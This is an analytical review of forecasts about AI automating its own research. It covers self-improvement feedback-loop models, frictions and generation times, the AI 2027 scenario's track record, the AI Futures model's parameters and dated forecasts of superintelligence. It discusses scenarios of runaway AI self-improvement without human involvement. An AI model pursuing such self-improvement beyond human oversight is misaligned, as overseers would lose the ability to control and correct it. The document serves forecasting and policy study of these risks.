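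The capability result of 3.45 looks less secure than such a high figure would suggest. It assumes that an AI can do any research task shorter than its time horizon, but METR's tasks are tidier than real research, and choosing a good question is hard for reasons other than how long it takes. The model also leaves out the compute used for experiments. The efficiency figure of 1.07 is calculated with staff as the only research input. Including compute, with Ho and Whitfill's weights and their growth rates for OpenAI, would lower it to 0.8.

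### Is the loop five to ten times too weak?

Naam concludes that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. Naam still expects very fast progress, and expects AI to improve itself without human help at some point, but doubts that this would lead to runaway progress without a major conceptual breakthrough.

We can check the size of the claimed shortfall using Cunningham and colleagues' condition. If the loop were 5 to 10 times too weak under that condition, each ECI point would raise research effort by only 1.5% to 3%, and total research effort would have grown by a factor of about 1.3 to 1.6 between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. That is believable, because if labour has only a third of the weight in research, a fourfold labour speed-up raises total effort by a factor of 1.6, which would make the loop about five times too weak.

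So Naam could well be right about the recent past. But his conclusion holds for the future only if the loop stays that weak, and Amdahl's law gives a good reason to expect it to strengthen as agents take over more of each project.

Naam supports the argument with evidence that AI is far from working by itself. OpenAI's agents failed or needed help on 14% of the research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. This is good evidence that full automation hadn't arrived, but weak evidence about whether progress would accelerate once it did. That depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find.

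METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed is also consistent with Naam's argument. Anthropic was adding staff and chips throughout, so its progress could speed up without a feedback loop strong enough to sustain itself.

### Losses in every round

Lambert (2026), who writes the Interconnects newsletter, argues in *Lossy self-improvement* that runaway progress has three requirements: AI must be able to keep improving itself, each improvement must lead to a bigger one, and the process must not lose efficiency. Lambert expects AI to become central to AI development but thinks friction will undermine all three, leaving progress closer to linear than exponential.

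One source of friction is that agents are best at improving a single number, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. Lambert estimates that more than 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance, especially when the model mustn't get worse at anything else. Another source of friction is that adding agents brings more repetition. Companies will also keep people in charge of billions of dollars' worth of chips, though Lambert considers this a minor drag.

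The third requirement is stricter than it needs to be. At an *r* of 1.2, each doubling of software takes 78% more work than the last, which is a large loss, but progress still accelerates because the workforce doubles each time. The frictions Lambert describes would prevent an explosion only if they pushed *r* below 1, and the essay doesn't estimate their size.

Whether progress looks linear also depends on the scale. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo rating but exponentially in strength, because the rating is the logarithm of a player's strength. The capabilities index similarly rises by about the same number of points each time effective compute multiplies by a fixed amount. Even on that scale, Anthropic's progress was accelerating when METR examined it, seven months after Lambert's essay.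 Lambert did predict a big step in 2026, with the gains leveling off later.

The economist Phil Trammell models the point about repetition in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). Two copies of the same discovery are worth no more than one, so extra researchers help only if they can do different useful things at the same time. No number of today's engineers could double a factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to try one change before they could plan the next. AI copies have the further problem that they tend to think alike. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

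Better tools for dividing up and combining work raise the number of researchers a company can use. If those tools improve as fast as the AI workforce grows, an *r* above 1 still leads to an explosion. If they improve somewhat more slowly, the explosion takes longer, and if they improve too slowly, progress speeds up but then settles at a steady rate. Nobody has measured which case applies. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and finding the point where extra agents mostly duplicate each other's work.

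### Waiting for each model to train

The formula for *r* assumes that every discovery immediately makes the AI researchers better, but many discoveries help only after the company trains a new model.

Suppose *r* is 1.2 and the first doubling takes a month. Without any delay, software would improve about 1,000-fold in six months. Now suppose improvements must go through a two-month training run before they help with research, and a new run starts whenever the last one ends. Software would then improve only about 200-fold in a year. Progress would still accelerate, but much more slowly.

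A company could use some of its efficiency gains to shorten its training runs. In Forethought's example, better methods make training 30 times as efficient. The company uses a threefold gain to cut a two-month run to 20 days and the remaining tenfold gain to train a better model. If it can keep doing this, each run is shorter than the last, so Forethought expects training time to delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

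*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* examines what happens if the runs can't keep getting shorter. It calls the time taken by one trip around the feedback loop the *generation time*. If the first generation takes two years, the second one year, the third six months and so on, infinitely many generations fit into four years, and ability mathematically goes to infinity. A minimum generation time prevents this, however much each generation improves, because only a finite number of generations can fit. If each generation were twice as good as the last and took at least two months, ability could grow no more than 64-fold a year.

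Some loops are much quicker than that. An agent can rewrite its own instructions in seconds, but it would soon run out of useful changes if the model underneath stayed the same. Changes to pretraining take months and can achieve much more. The paper therefore predicts that growth will speed up while AI shortens the loop, continue at a fast but steady rate, and then level off. It adds that a steady rate could still be dangerous, since a tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year. It suggests requiring the leading AI companies to report their generation times for pretraining and reinforcement learning.

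## When do forecasters expect each step?

Forecasters who model AI research in detail mostly expect AI to take over the coding at a leading company between late 2027 and the early 2030s, and to master the rest of the research a year or more later. One large panel expects a comparable level of ability around 2050. Different definitions explain only part of that gap.

### What AI 2027 predicted

In the AI 2027 scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain has a superhuman coder in March 2027. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, published when the scenario came out, summarised the later steps as AI passing the human level around mid-2027 and reaching superintelligence by early 2028.

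| Milestone | Arrival in the scenario | Assumed speed-up of software progress |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | 5 times |
| Superhuman AI researcher | mid-2027 | 25 times |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | late 2027 | 250 times |
| Artificial superintelligence | early 2028 | 2,000 times |

The forecasters estimated how long people would need to get from one milestone to the next without AI help, then divided by the speed-up from AI. Eli Lifland gives an example in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). If people would need three years to get from the superhuman coder to the superhuman AI researcher, and the coder makes progress five times as fast, the step takes about seven months. Lifland was giving the figures from memory, and the scenario allows a little less time. He considers the three-year estimate the weakest part of the method, because it is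 hard to know how to ask anyone for such an estimate.

The scenario was faster than its authors' median forecasts. Lifland put the median for the superhuman coder at 2030, later than the forecasting model's December 2028, to allow for mistakes in the model. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence was 2028. FutureSearch (2025), which helped write the timeline forecast, expected the superhuman coder to take about three times as long as the other forecasters did.

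### How the scenario has held up

AI Futures Project regularly compares its scenario with events. In April 2026, it estimated that the world was moving about 65% as fast as the scenario. In August, its estimate was 70% to 90%, depending on which measures it included and how it averaged them. At 75% of the scenario's pace, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028. Those dates imply that this milestone, which is easier to reach than the superhuman coder, comes about 20 months into the scenario.

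The individual measures varied widely around the average. AI's help with research lagged far behind the others, partly because the authors have since lowered their estimate of how much it was helping when the scenario began. Their least accurate prediction was about public interest in AI, which a survey found had hardly grown, but public interest has little effect on how fast the technology improves. The scenario also had China merging its AI projects and rushing to acquire chips by mid-2026, but there is no sign of either. The authors were more accurate in predicting a gap of about six months between the best American and Chinese models, which was about seven months by the Epoch Capabilities Index.

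Naam judges the scenario much more harshly, looking only at task length. In the scenario, agents could by late 2026 finish tasks that take people months, on a scale like METR's. Naam estimates that for real work inside OpenAI and Google, agents can complete tasks less than a hundredth as long with 80% reliability. A hundredfold gap is almost seven doublings, or about two years of progress at METR's latest rate.

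The scenario warned that real work would be harder than benchmark tasks, and some of the gap comes from how METR times its tasks. But Naam's measure is closer than most to what an Automated Coder would have to do, which is a reason to put less weight on the 70% to 90% figure.

Other forecasters have been too cautious. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) reports that its author predicted in mid-January how long the 50% time horizon would become during the year, and that by early March the prediction already looked too low.

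### How the AI Futures model works

The December 2025 model simulates the whole feedback loop, starting in the 2010s so that the authors can check it against history. It repeats these steps:

1. Multiply training compute by software efficiency to get effective compute. As this grows, AI can do a larger share of coding tasks, and does them more cheaply.
2. Combine the coding done by people and by AI. One kind of coding can barely replace another (ρ is −2), so a few tasks that AI can't do hold up the rest. Adding workers also brings diminishing returns: four times the labour counts as only twice as much.
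3. Combine coding labour with experiment compute, using the constant-elasticity formula, to get the rate of experiments. Here ρ is about −0.16, within the range that Davidson considers likely.
4. Multiply by research judgement. In the original version, the best researcher in a thousand had 3.7 times the judgement of the median one, so the same experiments produced 3.7 times as much value.
5. Add the result to all past research, which raises software efficiency. Each further gain takes more research than the last.
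6. Return to the first step with better software.

Faster coding can speed up this loop only up to a limit. As Lifland recalls the model's output, progress would be about 15 times as fast if coding became instant and free while judgement and chips stayed as they are. The authors are very unsure of this limit and give a 90% interval from 2 to about 200 times.

Judgement matters more because it multiplies the value of every experiment. AXRP reports the condition for progress to keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips through better judgement alone:

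m > β

Here *β* is the number of tenfold increases in total research needed to make software ten times as efficient, so it is the inverse of *r*. *m* is the number of tenfold increases in research effort that come from the better judgement this software brings. If *β* is 0.8, software becomes ten times as efficient when total research grows 6.3-fold. Progress then accelerates if the better software improves the AI's judgement more than 6.3-fold, say eightfold, and slows down if it improves judgement less than that, say fourfold.

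With Lifland's original parameters, the condition held in 38% of simulations. Simulations could also reach superintelligence fairly quickly without this kind of explosion, since the median one took five years to get there from the Automated Coder.

### The parameter that matters most after coding

The time from automated coding to automated research depends most on how fast AI's judgement improves across the human range as effective compute grows. The model measures this rate in standard deviations of human skill. Lifland's median estimate is 2.3, co-author Brendan Halstead's is 2.69, and Kokotajlo's is 3.

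These differences compound. Lifland and Kokotajlo both now assume that the best researcher's judgement is about four times as valuable as the median researcher's. By the time the judgement of Lifland's AI had improved from the median researcher's level to the best researcher's, a fourfold gain, Kokotajlo's AI would have made a sixfold gain. After twice as much progress, the gains would be 16-fold and 37-fold.

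There is very little evidence about the slope. The authors surveyed researchers about how much judgement varies between people, and looked at how quickly AI had passed through the human range in other fields. Lifland raised the slope from 2.1 in August after seeing early results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on research problems with checkable answers. The model also relies on a guess about what happens beyond the human range. Under its original formula, an AI nine standard deviations above the median researcher would have judgement about 50 times as valuable as that researcher's, but nobody knows whether research ideas can be that much better.

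This interval also depends on several other inputs, including how much slower research would be with a tenth of the compute for experiments and how good an AI's judgement is when it takes over coding.

The forecasters then adjust the model's output. Lifland's median time from Automated Coder to superintelligence is two years, with about a one-in-five chance that it takes more than ten. The model doesn't include AI that speeds up chip production, so both Lifland and Halstead shorten its slowest outcomes. Halstead also gives a 25% chance that unknown bottlenecks would make even the fastest outcomes take at least six months.

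Subtracting one median date from another overstates the time between milestones. In the AXRP interview, Lifland's median dates for the Automated Coder and for an AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks (TED-AI) were three years apart, but Lifland's median for the time between them was about 1.25 years. The figures differ because each step has a small chance of taking very long, and the later date includes the possible delays from both steps.

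### Three ways to date the Automated Coder

The model first dated the Automated Coder using METR's time horizons, which requires someone to choose the horizon an AI must reach to qualify. In April, AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo had cut this requirement from three years to one, at 80% reliability, because he found Claude Opus 4.6 so impressive.

Opus 4.6 had an 80% time horizon of 70 minutes. Reaching a working year of 2,000 hours would take almost 11 doublings, which at Kokotajlo's rate of one every four months would happen in September 2029. Kokotajlo's median was earlier, in mid-2028, because doublings get faster in the model. The size of this speedup is so uncertain that changing it alone can move the arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

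In August, the project added a method based on how much AI speeds up coding. In the simple version, you subtract 1 from the speed-up and assume that the remainder doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimated that coding was twice as fast with AI, that the remainder doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20. Going from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Changing one estimate at a time gives these dates:

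| Change from Kokotajlo's estimates | Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Coding is only 1.2 times as fast today | May 2029 |
| Coding is already 4 times as fast | September 2027 |
| The remainder doubles every 3.6 months | November 2027 |
| An Automated Coder needs a speed-up of 32 | September 2028 |

The faster doubling time comes from surveys in which Anthropic's staff reported a speed-up of 1.25 times and, seven months later, 4 times. The project used a longer interval in its calculation because Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend. But the surveys aren't very comparable, because the first figure is a median for 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code and the second is a geometric mean.

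A reader of the update made the more basic objection that a multiplier on human coders' output is little help in predicting what happens when there are no human coders. The reply to AI Futures Project was that AI is taking over coding gradually, so the speed-up shows how close it is to doing everything. That seems reasonable if the last tasks to be automated are like the earlier ones. If some are much harder, the speed-up could become very large while a company still needed a few engineers.

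The third method extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company, which has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the capabilities index. Revenue is a weak guide because it also depends on prices, competition and how quickly customers adopt the product.

Kokotajlo got similar dates from all three methods, which made him somewhat more confident. But the same people chose the inputs for all three, and they acknowledge they may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing.

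These forecasts have moved both earlier and later. Between December 2025 and April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The August update moved the dates slightly earlier again. A reader who looked up Kokotajlo's new forecast quoted a median of October 2027 from the coding speed-up method, with an 80% interval from November 2026 to May 2031. The same reader quoted an overall median of November 2028 for TED-AI. Halstead gives a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035.

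Newspapers reported the December version as a long delay. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* gave 2034 as the new horizon for superintelligence. Lifland says journalists attributed the dates on the model's front page to Kokotajlo, although they came from Lifland's parameters. Both forecasters still considered 2028 or 2029 the most likely single year for AI to reach the level of top experts. Lifland's median was later because of a long tail of slow outcomes, in which growth in chips and staff tapers off in the 2030s before AI reaches that level.

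### Targets and forecasts from elsewhere

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October 2025 that the company had an internal goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but might fail. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had met its earlier goal of an automated research intern. The 2028 date is what OpenAI is aiming for, and Altman didn't give a probability of meeting it. The term "automated AI researcher" is also loose enough that OpenAI could meet the goal with a system that still needs people to set its direction.

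According to *Eliezer Yudkowsky Post-Debate Reaction, Elon's New Frenemy* (Shapira, 2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance of recursive self-improvement by the end of 2028. If Clark meant the term in Anthropic's usual strict sense, this is one of the most aggressive forecasts from anyone at an AI company.

In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research put the chance of Anthropic's "powerful AI" arriving by early 2027 at only about 6%. In spring 2026, Greenblatt doubled the estimated chance of fully automated AI R&D by the end of 2028 from 15% to 30%. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* explains why. Greenblatt thought the best agents could already succeed about half the time on easy-to-check software tasks that would take a person somewhere between a month and several years.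 Greenblatt added that little of today's AI research consists of such tasks.

*AIs Tackle Months of Verifiable SWE, Boosting Timelines*, a summary of that post, lists these probabilities:

| Milestone | By end of 2026 | By end of 2027 | By end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | 11% | 27% | 39% |
| AI R&D parity: a company would rather lose all its human researchers than go back to the AI of 2020 | 7% | 19% | 30% |
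| TED-AI | 4% | 12% | 19% |

The shortest timeline comes from Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. In an interview covered in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), he gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow. By superintelligence he meant AI much better than humans at almost everything.

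Christiano had changed his mind because of AI's recent results in mathematics and computer science, and METR's recent finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. In the second of three public lectures that month, he said that October's advances in mathematics had surpassed those of the previous decade, and asked what would follow if the same happened in machine learning. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports his view that machine learning is messier than mathematics and more limited by compute, but gets far more attention and investment. Those differences are large, and AI research also has nothing like a proof checker, so the surge in mathematics is good evidence that AI can advance suddenly, but weaker evidence that AI research will speed up in the same way.

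Larger or more varied groups have expected slower progress. In METR's 2025 pilot study, a few AI experts and skilled forecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast by 2029. The median expert said about 20% and the median forecaster about 8%. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its own panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record on past questions) said 2047.

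### Definitions or real disagreement?

Forecasts can depend heavily on how the milestone is defined. Greenblatt's table gives a 39% probability that AI will automate coding by the end of 2028, and a 19% probability that it will match top experts at nearly everything by then.

Forecasters who use the same definition can differ just as much. Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI is November 2028, so he gives it at least a 50% chance by the end of that year, while Greenblatt gives it 19%. Christiano gives superintelligence a one-third chance by November 2027. Kokotajlo's August forecast, as quoted by a reader, gave TED-AI only a 23% chance by the end of 2027, even though it is an easier milestone. Some of that difference may be because Christiano had seen three more months of evidence.

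Definitions explain even less of the gap with the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. Its milestone covers every non-physical occupation but requires only the skill of a 90th-percentile professional, whereas TED-AI has to match the top experts. Yet in April, Lifland, one of the slower forecasters at the AI Futures Project, had a median of around 2033 or 2034 for TED-AI, more than a decade before the panel's dates. The panel's medians don't show why its dates are so much later. Someone would choose a late date if they expected experiments or data to run short, or if they hadn't considered that AI might speed up its own development.

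The reasons for disagreement are clearer for Kokotajlo and Lifland, who share a model. According to AI Futures Project, their biggest difference about the period before automated coding is probably intuition. When they extrapolate from recent coding agents, 2027 or 2028 feels right to Kokotajlo, while Lifland's intuition is later. Lifland also adds time because training data may be a tighter bottleneck than the model assumes. For the period after automated coding, they disagree mainly about how fast AI's research judgement will improve. Their dates haven't converged with the evidence from 2026, and one of the forecasters said in the comments on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that this was a growing cause of "angst".

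### If companies slow down on purpose

The AI Futures Project now assumes in its forecasts that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Until August, the project hadn't made this clear. Some of its forecasters were already assuming it, but the supporting documents implied the opposite. Christiano's one-third chance depends on the same assumption. So neither forecast is the probability that these systems will appear by a given date, which also depends on what companies and governments decide.

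That became a practical question in November 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. One proposal was that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI #197* that Anthropic has also taken some measures without waiting for a law.

In AI 2027, three steps separate the superhuman coder from superintelligence, and together they take about a year. A wait at each step would add six to nine months. On Lifland's slower path, where the same steps could take ten years, such waits would matter little unless there were many more of them. They would also delay the first Automated Coder only slightly, since most of the work towards it comes before AI can build its successors.

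*AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's July 2026 scenario of what governments ought to do, describes a much longer slowdown. In the scenario, AI development pauses at about the level of top human experts, and AI begins to solve problems such as disease and ageing only in the late 2030s.
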